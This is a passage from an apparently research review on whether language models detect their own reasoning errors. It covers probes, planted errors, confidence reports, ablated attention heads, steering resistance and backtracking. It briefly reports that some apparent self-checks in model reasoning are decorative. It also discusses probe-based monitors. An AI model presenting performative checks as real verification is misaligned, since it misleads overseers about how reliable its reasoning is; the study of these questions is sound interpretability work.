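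Probes trained on outcomes do better. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on models' own solutions to competition mathematics problems, with no planted errors. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 in four other models. Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

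Much of the probe's success may come from recognising hard problems. When Yuan and colleagues used it to choose among 12 attempts at the same problem, the chosen attempt was right 62% of the time for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B model, compared with 56% and 72% for random choice and 75% for both models with a majority vote. On average, the probe did give wrong attempts higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem, but the difference was too small to help much with selection.

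### What the models said and what repairs achieved

Goel and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the researchers report that answers with high ratings were wrong about as often as those with low ratings, although they don't give the error rates. This suggests that the ratings were of little use in predicting which corrupted traces would lead to wrong answers. The result doesn't show whether a planted error lowers confidence, because the models rated their confidence only on corrupted traces.

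The experimenters next used the probe as a monitor. Whenever its score crossed a threshold, they tried one of three repairs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted traces:

| Repair | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model write the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several continuations and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 |

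The third repair also rescued four answers and broke none in Llama 3.1 8B. Goel and colleagues prefer it because it breaks few answers, but in Qwen, rewriting the previous step had a net gain of five answers, compared with three for the third repair. These gains are too small to settle which repair is better. The effects also varied by error type. Rewriting rescued seven traces with a wrong unit and broke one, but rescued only two with a confused percentage and broke four.

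Rewriting the step reduced the share of corrupted traces on which the probe fired from nearly all to about a third, but accuracy barely improved. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the state the probe detects isn't the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But the models also failed most of the clean problems, so they would often fail even with the planted error removed.

### Does the probe detect errors or unusual numbers?

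A probe might detect corruption even if the model hasn't checked any arithmetic. Correct values come from a limited set of templates and numbers, so a wrong value may be detectable because it is unusual. In the pen problem, a value ten times too large would be 240, which may never appear as a correct answer to a question of that type.

Goel and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They first held out whole problems, so that no version of a test problem appeared in training, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003. They then trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. It scored above 0.91 in every case, including when the held-out errors were values only one too high. The probe therefore hadn't just memorised individual problems or learned the signs of one type of error. But it could still have learned which numbers are typical of correct steps, since the test problems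 came from the same templates.

Another of their results strengthens this worry. When they averaged the vectors over all tokens in the prompt, a probe on the embedding layer reached an AUROC of about 0.91. At that layer the network hasn't combined information across tokens, so the probe can detect only which tokens appear in the prompt, not whether 10 is the right answer to 4 × 6. At the last token, the AUROC rose from 0.5 to about 0.9 after a single layer. Goel and colleagues treat this jump as a sign of computation, but one layer of attention could produce it just by gathering the same token information at the last token.

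Some of the remaining improvement, from about 0.91 to 0.99, may reflect real checking. To find out, experimenters could use the same number as a right answer in one problem and a wrong answer in another. For example, "10" is correct for 4 + 6 but wrong for 4 × 6, so the number alone would not indicate whether the answer was right.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gives better evidence of internal checking because its probes detected a model's own arithmetic errors. The probes performed near chance until about layer 15, then reached 80% to 90% accuracy in the final layers. A signal that appears that late is less likely to come merely from unusual tokens.

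### Does confidence fall when a model makes a mistake?

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether a written confidence number can itself prompt a correction, using four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. Theron planted only the confidence numbers; the errors were the models' own.

The models solved school and competition mathematics problems step by step. After each step they wrote two percentages: their confidence that the step was correct, and their confidence that every step so far was correct, which Theron calls on-track confidence. Theron kept problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, then had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each solution without seeing the percentages. Claude located an error in 2,017 solutions. On 100 solutions with known errors, it picked the exact step 85 times.

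| Model | On-track confidence at the first error | Errors where it fell by 10 points or more | Matched correct steps where it did | AUROC for errors, comparing steps at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

The models' confidence hardly responded to their mistakes. Llama showed a small effect, but its confidence did not drop noticeably for more than nine in ten errors. Every step after an error counts as off track, so late steps are more likely to be off track than early ones. Theron therefore compared steps at the same position. The step number alone predicted whether a step was off track with an AUROC of about 0.7, better than any model's stated confidence.

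The models also failed to account for uncertainty accumulating across steps. If a model is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, it should be only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ sure that all five are right. On average, each model's on-track confidence at the error was instead within half a percentage point of its confidence in that single step.

### Writing doubt into the text

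Theron then cut solutions off just after the first wrong step and replaced both confidence percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%. In another condition, Theron kept the original percentages and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error" after them, using the actual step number. The model then continued from there eight times with random sampling. Each model had 80 cut-off solutions, except Phi-4, which had 25. For comparison, Theron also inserted 95% and 10% after correct steps.

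The table shows how often the continuations reached the right final answer.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, "Wait" | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

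All four models made more corrections when a wrong step was followed by a confidence report of 10% than when it was followed by one of 95%. The problem, the reasoning and the activations before the number were the same in both conditions, so the number must have caused the difference. This result is expected under the third causal structure, in which the written report itself prompts the correction. The result doesn't rule out a shared internal state as well, because the experiment didn't manipulate any state that existed before the number.

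The 95% condition isn't entirely neutral. Phi-4 normally wrote numbers close to 100%, so 95% may have signaled doubt. It raised the share of Phi-4's continuations with words such as "wait" or "recalculate" from 0.5% to 20.5%, but didn't lead to more correct answers. Planting 10% still improved results compared with the models' original numbers, but for Llama and Mistral the improvement was smaller than in the comparison with 95%. Llama, for instance, gained 7.4 percentage points over its original numbers and 10.2 over the planted 95%.

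In a second version, the prompt told models to re-examine their work if on-track confidence fell below 50%. With that confidence at 10%, Qwen reached the correct answer in 38.0% of cases, Llama in 32.5%, Mistral in 9.4% and Phi-4 in 38.5%. These results show that the models can follow a rule about the number, but the version without the rule is better evidence of a link they had already learned.

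The same low number caused harm after correct steps. Llama's success rate fell by 13 points, and by almost 23 when the prompt included the rule. With the rule, Theron found nearly as much backtracking after correct steps as after wrong ones:

| Model | Backtracking after a wrong step marked 10% | Backtracking after a correct step marked 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 91.7% |
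| Mistral 7B | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% |

In signal detection terms, the planted number mostly changed the models' bias towards reconsidering, not their ability to tell right steps from wrong ones. Low confidence can therefore help only if something else puts it in the right places. Theron calculates how accurate an outside monitor would have to be. Let $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ be the gain from writing 10% instead of 95% after a wrong step, and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ the loss after a correct one. If a share $\pi$ of the steps the monitor flags are really wrong, the intervention helps on average when

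$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Without the rule in the prompt, this threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4, 56% for Llama and 67% for Mistral. The calculation applies to a single flag raised at the right moment. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would raise at least one false alarm in 23% of solutions with five correct steps before the error.

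### Why the number doesn't fall on its own

Theron leaves open three explanations for why stated confidence stayed high. The first is commitment. After writing a step, a model may be more likely to produce text that affirms it, and a planted low number interrupts this tendency. Theron suggests testing this by showing the model its own steps in a fresh prompt. *Self-Correction Bench* ran a similar test by moving models' own uncorrected errors into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so commitment may explain only a small part of the problem. The test isn't conclusive, because the models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the errors they missed.

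The models may also be too weak to check the mathematics while solving a problem. Theron points out that Phi-4 is a much better problem-solver than the other three models but was no better at noticing its errors. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because Theron chose problems of intermediate difficulty for each model separately, so Phi-4's problems were probably harder. Phi-4's confidence was also so close to 100% everywhere that it had little room to vary.

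Finally, the models may register errors internally but fail to reflect them in the confidence percentages they report. Yuan and colleagues' probe results fit this explanation, though their probe may mostly detect hard problems. Theron didn't measure token probabilities or probe the activations, so the study can't test this explanation directly.

Theron's figures hint that Llama reacted to errors not reflected in its stated confidence. With the rule in the prompt and 95% written after the step, Llama backtracked in 49.1% of continuations from wrong steps. Theron puts the rate after correct steps marked 95% at 4.5% or less in every model. The stated confidence was the same in both cases, so Llama must have reacted to something else in the text. It may not have recognised the mistake straight away, because the count covers the whole continuation and a wrong step can lead to an obviously impossible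 result later.

If a model's reported confidence rarely falls at an error, a drop can rarely prompt a correction. The written report can cause corrections in these models, but it probably explains few of the ones they make unaided. Planted low numbers are unusual text for models that almost always write 95% or more. The models might respond differently to low numbers they had written themselves, but Theron found only 53 large drops at errors across the four models, too few to test this well.

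### Typos in the question

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) put the errors in the question instead of the reasoning, by swapping letters in school mathematics problems. They compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which start with a hidden answer and reveal its tokens over several passes. They measured log-probability confidence and did not directly measure stated confidence.

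When LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model, or Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model, got an answer wrong, the experimenters asked it to rewrite the garbled question and solve the new version. LLaDA corrected 23.3% of the errors it had made with at least 90% confidence, and Llama corrected 22.6%. But LLaDA's average confidence was almost the same for wrong answers (0.983) as for right ones (0.986), while Llama's was slightly lower for wrong answers (0.887) than for right ones (0.901).

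Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models are equally able to repair the question, but that only the ordinary model, Llama, becomes less confident when the question is garbled. If so, a model can recover from a problem without its confidence falling. However, Llama's drop in confidence is small, and its recovery rate covers only 93 of its 274 errors. The typos also reduced how well confidence separated right from wrong answers at least as much in Llama, where AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.628, as in LLaDA, where it fell from 0.666 to 0.575. Llama's advantage on garbled questions predated the typos and wasn't statistically significant.

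The same study supports the distinction between detecting an error and predicting a failure. A probe could tell garbled from clean questions in LLaDA with an AUROC above 0.99, but its score barely predicted which answers were wrong (0.533). A probe trained instead on whether answers were correct reached 0.665. Steering LLaDA along that probe's direction while it generated answers didn't change its accuracy.

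### Are planted errors like a model's own?

We can learn about self-correction from these experiments only if models treat planted errors roughly as they treat their own. There was already reason to doubt this for trivia answers, because Gemma rejected planted wrong answers far more often than its own.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared how models handle planted and natural mistakes. They trained three small models to solve four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in steps. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted mistakes, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers then gave the models unfinished solutions ending in either a planted mistake or one that a counterpart, trained only on correct solutions, had made on its own.

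On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognised 94% of the planted mistakes but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 1B recognised 83% of the planted mistakes and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen did better on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the natural mistakes. But it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct a natural mistake, it repeated the mistake.

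For multiplication, the experimenters generated 10,000 planted mistakes at each point where a model had gone wrong, and for over 95% of the natural mistakes, at least one planted mistake matched exactly. Wu and colleagues argue that the context, rather than the mistake itself, makes the difference. A planted mistake can fall on a step the model would normally get right, so recalculating exposes it, whereas a natural mistake falls where the model tends to go wrong, and recalculating can give the same wrong result. Fleming and Daw describe this problem for first-order systems.

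Where the error appears in a conversation matters too. *Self-Correction Bench* planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

Across 14 ordinary models, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors planted in the model's own reply than for the same errors in the user's message. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of them in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. The models therefore had the knowledge to fix many of these planted errors but didn't use it unprompted.

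Asking models directly whether someone has altered their reasoning does not easily solve these problems. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites two studies that did this and found only modest detection rates. It also warns that models tend to answer yes to such questions, which can make them look better at detecting changes than they are.

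## Disabling the components that detect errors

Researchers can plant errors in the text, but they can also look inside a network for the parts that detect errors, disable them and measure which abilities get worse. If disabling them also made the model's stated confidence less accurate, the same parts would probably serve both error detection and confidence reporting. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for such parts in models that solve number puzzles, check simple sums or recover from steering.

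### A puzzle with a verdict after every attempt

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve Countdown puzzles, where it must combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the model can combine 20, 14 and 40 as 40 × 14 ÷ 20 to reach a target of 28.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for right answers and for keeping its reasoning in a set format. This kind of training often makes a model's output much less varied, an effect called mode collapse. Mode collapse is usually a drawback, but here it made verification easy to locate. The trained model tries one combination after another and follows each with a fixed verdict, "(this works)" if it reached the target or "(not 28)" if it didn't. Because the verdict always appears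 in the same place and starts with either "this" or "not", the researchers could compare the activations there for successful and failed attempts. In free-form reasoning, a model might check its work at any point and in any words.

The puzzle also suggests how the mechanism might work. The prompt contains the target number, so the model can check an attempt by attending to that number and comparing it with the attempt's result.

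Besides attention, every layer of the network has a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Its output is a weighted sum

$$\sum_j m_j v_j,$$

where training fixes the vectors $v_j$ and the weights $m_j$ depend on the input. To find the vectors involved in verification, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe in each layer to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Its accuracy mostly stayed above 90% after the first few layers. In each layer, they then picked the 50 vectors $v_j$ closest to the probe's "success" direction and the 50 closest to its "failure" direction. Many of these vectors favour recognisable words. Some success vectors promote "yes", "exactly" or "correctly", and some failure vectors promote Chinese words for "failed" or "impossible".

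Zeroing the success vectors in the second half of the network weakened the verdict but usually didn't reverse it. For correct attempts, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Zeroing the failure vectors as well disrupted verification more, even though those vectors should favour "not". This happens because inactive units in this network have a slightly negative weight $m_j$ instead of zero. After a correct attempt, the failure vectors are inactive, so the negative weights reverse them, and a reversed failure vector often points towards success.

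### Three heads in layer 17

Each attention layer consists of several heads, which have their own weights and can attend to different earlier tokens. Lee and colleagues looked for heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model had just reached it. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads, almost all in layers 1 to 22. They scored each of these heads by how strongly its output weights would activate the success vectors, then disabled them one at a time until verification failed. It failed after they had disabled three heads, all in layer 17.

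The test used 300 puzzles for which the model had originally found and confirmed a solution. Whenever the model was about to write a verdict, the experimenters zeroed the output weights of the chosen heads. The model almost always rejected its correct solution and kept searching, whether they disabled the 33 heads or just the three. Disabling the three heads also lowered the activations of most of the strongest success vectors to near zero or below, as expected if the heads activate those vectors.

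As a baseline, Lee and colleagues disabled random sets of 33 or three heads, with five sets of each size. This is a weak control, because only about 6% of the model's heads pay much attention to the target. When they ranked the heads in other ways, they had to disable up to 17, rather than three, to stop verification completely, although every ranking's set included the same head in layer 17. They therefore describe the three heads as a critical component of a larger circuit.

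The intervention made the model reject right answers, which is the opposite of missing an error. The model seems to write "not" by default when it has no evidence of a match, which makes sense in a puzzle where most attempts fail. But an intervention that only biased the model towards "not" would have the same effect. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by comparing the model's scores for "this" and "not" after right and wrong attempts. If the model uses these heads to check for a match, disabling them should remove the difference in scores between right and wrong attempts. If the intervention only adds a bias, the scores should shift towards "not" after both, but the difference should remain.

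In the base model, before reinforcement learning, disabling the heads that attend to the target also disrupted verification almost every time, but disabling only the three heads did so less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, was harder to disrupt. Even with 351 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it usually corrected itself after wrongly rejecting a solution, for example by writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The researchers take this as a hint of a larger verification circuit. The timing of the intervention might also explain the recovery. If they again disabled the heads only when a verdict was due, the heads were working normally when the model wrote "Wait".

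These heads probably couldn't catch an error like "Sydney", because a trivia question contains no target to compare the answer with. Lee and colleagues speculate that checks based on general knowledge use similar directions in the activations, but they didn't test this and say it is less obvious where those directions would appear.

### Checking a sum by comparing digits

A model can also check an answer against other numbers in its own solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each problem required one addition, such as finding how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and gets 8 more. The prompt included a worked solution and ended with "The above reasoning is", which the model completed with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

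The experimenters put an error in the sum, in the final answer or in both. They gave each model a right and a wrong version of every solution, and counted the pair as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly.

| Planted error | Example | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the sum | 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 60.5% | 99.0% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
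| In the final answer | 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 59.0% | 98.5% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| The same error in both | 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 12.4% | 3.4% | 12.3% | 41.0% |

Guessing at random would get 25% of the pairs right, and calling every solution valid would get none right. The models accepted most solutions that repeated the same wrong number, even though all four gave the right result every time they had to complete the sum themselves.

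To find the components involved, Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. For each connection in the network, it estimates how much the preference for "invalid" over "valid" would change if the activation came from the prompt with the error:

$$\Delta P \approx (z_{\text{error}} - z_{\text{correct}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}.$$

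Here $z$ is the activation and $P$ is the preference, with the gradient taken on the prompt without the error. The researchers ranked the connections by the size of this estimate and added them in that order until the selected connections reproduced the full network's preference almost exactly. This took between 100 and about 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

Many of the important connections involved what the paper calls consistency heads, which are attention heads in the early and middle layers that compare digits. One of them, in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from a digit in the final answer to the corresponding digit in the sum when the two match. Suppose the correct result is 13. If the sum gives 16 and the final answer is 13, only the first digits match. If both are 16, both digits match, as they do when both are 13. The head therefore can't distinguish a correct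 solution from one that repeats a miscalculation.

The models also seem to compute the correct sum too late for the check to use it. A head in layer 12 can only read what earlier layers have produced, and linear probes could generally read the correct sum only in the upper layers, after the consistency heads have compared the digits. Phi-3-Mini seems to support this explanation, because it caught the most repeated errors and probes could partly read the correct sum in its middle layers. But one of the paper's captions reports the same probe result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest.

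This predicts that models will catch numbers that contradict each other but miss a miscalculation when the rest of the solution is consistent with it. That is a serious weakness for self-correction, because a model that miscalculates usually carries the wrong value forward. The corrupted traces that Goel and colleagues used also carry the wrong value forward.

### Making the check work again

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether the consistency heads could make a model reject an error it would otherwise miss, but did not ablate them. They took solutions with the same error in both places and replaced the attention patterns of two to six heads with patterns from solutions where only the sum was wrong. All four models then rejected many more of the repeated errors. Using random heads for comparison, the researchers conclude that a few consistency heads can control the verdict.

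The test shows that these heads influence the verdict, but not that the models need them to detect errors. The experimenters also multiplied the copied attention patterns by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's attention from one position normally adds up to 1, so the intervention put the heads in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

In another test, the researchers gave the check access to the model's own arithmetic. Qwen2.5-1.5B reads numbers one digit at a time, so at the first digit of "16" it is already predicting the second. The layer 22 vector at that position presumably contains the 3 that the model predicts after the 1. The researchers added this vector to layer 1 at the next position, where the text has a 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on solutions where only the sum was wrong. Two other models also improved substantially, and Llama 3.2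 3B improved modestly.

However, this repair probably depends on the errors being planted. Qwen predicted a 3 and the text had a 6, so there was a mismatch to detect. If Qwen had miscalculated and written "16" itself, it would have predicted the 6, and there would have been no mismatch. Fleming and Daw's first-order systems have the same limitation.

### Restarting after drifting off topic

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied larger mistakes, in which a model starts answering a different question. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B for 38 everyday explanations, such as how to calculate probability, and steered it towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one case, steering towards body positions made the model describe how to calculate probability while standing or sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!"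 and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still active.

To choose steering directions, the experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation vector down into a few active features from a large set. They set the strength of each direction so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the text explicitly started over. Llama restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. Without steering, none of the five models in the study restarted in 7,892 responses.

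To find features involved in the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues collected ordinary answers to the 38 questions and shuffled them so that each answer went with the wrong question. They found 26 features that responded differently to matching and mismatched pairs, then removed these features' contributions while Llama generated steered answers. As a control, they did the same with three random sets of 26 features that matched the originals in how often and how strongly they were active.

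| Features removed | Steered responses | Average score of first attempt | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,877 | 26.3 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected features | 4,875 | 27.4 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features | 14,450 | 27.1 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing the selected features reduced the number of restarts from about 360 to 270, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. First attempts stayed about as good. In every condition, roughly half the restarts improved the answer, so the features affect whether Llama restarts but not how well it does afterwards. Three quarters of the restarts remained, so Llama can also restart without these features.

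The features may help Llama announce a restart rather than detect that it has drifted. About half of them were no more active for mismatched answers than for matching ones. On 20 new questions, removing only the features that were more active for mismatched answers reduced restarts from 9.6% to 5.4%, and removing only the others reduced them to 4.6%. If the effect came purely from detecting drift, removing the second group should have reduced restarts less. Each condition had only about 240 responses, though, so the comparison is weak. The count also excludes responses in which the model returned to the topic without announcing it, so these would look uncorrected.

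Llama can detect an off-topic answer from the text alone, without any signal from the steering. When the experimenters turned off steering and had Llama continue from its earlier off-topic text, it restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a similar steered condition. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered ones. The steering therefore mostly made it harder for Llama to recover.

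Training a model to restart more often doesn't necessarily make the restarts more useful. After McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu et al., 2025) reports a similar result in very small transformers, where reinforcement learning encouraged frequent reflection but didn't reliably reduce verification errors.

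### Measuring stated confidence after the ablation

None of these three studies of detection components measured stated confidence before or after an intervention. Lee and colleagues recorded the probability of the word "this", Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded verdicts, and McKenzie and colleagues recorded restarts and scores from another model. Two of the 26 features in the steering study have automatically generated labels that mention uncertainty, but the researchers warn that such labels are unreliable. The post-answer ablations in Gemma covered both confidence ratings and verdicts, but in separate studies. They also replaced whole vectors instead of targeting parts that detect errors.

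The addition problems would allow a simple first test, in which experimenters ask the model for a confidence rating instead of a verdict. If the rating depends on the consistency heads, a solution that gives 16 twice should get about the same rating as a correct one, and a solution that gives 16 and then 13 should get a lower one. Ablating the heads should then raise the second solution's rating. The trained Countdown model would be less suitable, because mode collapse may have left it unable to write anything except its usual reasoning.

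For a fuller test, researchers could use Gemma and trivia questions. They would collect right and wrong answers to the same questions and put each answer in three prompts, all beginning with the question, the answer and a newline. The first prompt would ask for a confidence rating, the second for a verdict and the third for a new answer. On half the questions, they would look for components whose mean ablation lowers the $d'$ of the verdict. On the other half, they would ablate those components only in the opening text that the three prompts share. Because attention is causal, the activations there are identical in all three prompts, so the ablation removes the same information each time.

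The researchers would measure how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question, how many errors the model corrects and how many right answers it abandons. They would also repeat the request for a new answer with a confidence number in the text, using the number the model gave before the ablation. The three causal structures predict different results:

| Measure after the ablation | One shared state | Two states that follow difficulty | The written number prompts correction |
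|---|---|---|---|
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Corrections with the number hidden | Fewer | Fewer | Rare before and after |
| Corrections with the original number in the text | Still fewer | Still fewer | Unchanged |

If disabling the components moved all the confidence ratings up or down together, but the ratings still separated right from wrong answers as well as before, the disabled components would affect the model's general level of confidence rather than its ability to judge answers.

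Even if the ablation made both the ratings and the verdicts worse, the model might still evaluate the answer separately for each. Both tasks require reading the answer, so disabling heads that read "Sydney" would harm both. The same problem applies to the three Countdown heads, because judging any attempt requires reading the target. Researchers could check for this by asking the ablated model to repeat the answer or say whether it names a city. If it still could, a general failure to read the answer would be less likely to explain the results. As a second control, they could ablate random components with similar activity, as in the steering study. Unchanged ratings would also be hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate for the ablated ones.

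The existing trivia data should be large enough for this experiment. Gemma corrected about 310 of its roughly 1,770 wrong answers in the error-detection study. If the ablation reduced corrections by a quarter, as it reduced restarts in Llama, Gemma would correct about 78 fewer answers, a difference of more than three standard errors.

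## Backtracking in reasoning models and their internal confidence

Most reasoning models learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. They check their work at irregular points, unlike the Countdown model that Lee and colleagues trained. A model may reach an answer, write "Wait", and then backtrack by rechecking a step, trying another method or returning to an option it had dropped. It often does this without being prompted to reconsider. If stated confidence and self-correction share an internal state, that state should also affect when a model backtracks.

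### Finding backtracking in a trace

The simplest way to find backtracking is to search for marker words. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) counts a response as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, including "Wait", "Actually" and "I made a mistake". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". The researchers also checked a search for "wait" against GPT-4o's labels for individual sentences. GPT-4o had labelled 63% of the sentences the search found as backtracking, and the search found 65% of all the sentences with that label. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they judged about 83% of the search results to be real backtracking.

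Even real backtracking doesn't mean the model has found an error. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied answer proposals, which are sentences where a model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. They collected about 9,400 responses from three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general academic questions, and used another language model to find the proposals in them.

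| Model | Responses with only one distinct answer | Average number of proposals in those responses | Proposals before the last that a backtracking word follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% |

In most responses, the model proposes the same answer repeatedly, often with a "Wait" in between. It may fix a calculation slip before its first proposal, but the later checks don't change its answer. *AhaPro* (2026) cites other studies in which such "Wait" turns didn't necessarily improve performance and some apparent self-checks were decorative. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test for a moment of insight. Earlier training versions of the model must have failed on the problem and rarely changed course on it, and the current version must be right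 more often when it does change course.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to track which answer DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B were leaning towards. Backtracking occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts. This is compatible with the repeated proposals, because a model can switch between options before it writes a full answer. But the finding concerns whole responses, so it doesn't establish that each "Wait" marks a shift.

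### A direction that works only after reasoning training

Ward and colleagues looked for the origin of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. They generated responses to 300 prompts and had GPT-4o label the backtracking sentences. They ran the same text through the reasoning model and the original base model. For each model, they computed a steering vector by averaging activations over short windows of tokens linked to backtracking and subtracting the average over all windows. Steering worked best at about layer 10 of 32, with windows 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began. That is usually the start of the previous sentence, so the vector reflects something the network computed before it wrote "Wait".

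The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training taught the model to use a representation that already existed for some other purpose.

To test whether any disturbance to the network would have the same effect, they compared the vector with five alternatives: the average activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, a vector from sentences that deduce something, and a vector from sentences that set up the problem. All five induced less backtracking than the original vector. However, random noise noticeably increased the use of "Wait" while the text stayed coherent, so disturbance alone can cause some backtracking.

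The vector doesn't simply promote the word "wait". When the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that converts activations into token scores (a technique called the logit lens), the resulting scores didn't favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers of the reasoning model did favour such words, but they were less effective for steering.

This direction explains only part of the behaviour. It was active across much of the ordinary text and was a poor probe for backtracking. The model sometimes backtracked without it and did not always backtrack when it was present. Steering worked only at moderate strengths. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model combines several such signals.

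They didn't test the direction against stated confidence, so it's unclear whether it represents doubt. They also didn't measure whether the extra backtracking fixed any errors. Some of the increase may come from the model writing "wait" without backtracking, because under strong steering GPT-4o judged only 48% of the sentences found by searching for "wait" to be backtracking.

### A direction for being on the right track

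Jiang and colleagues started from success and failure instead of backtracking. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward a system can expect from then on. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether Qwen3-8B tracks something similar, such as how likely its current approach is to work.

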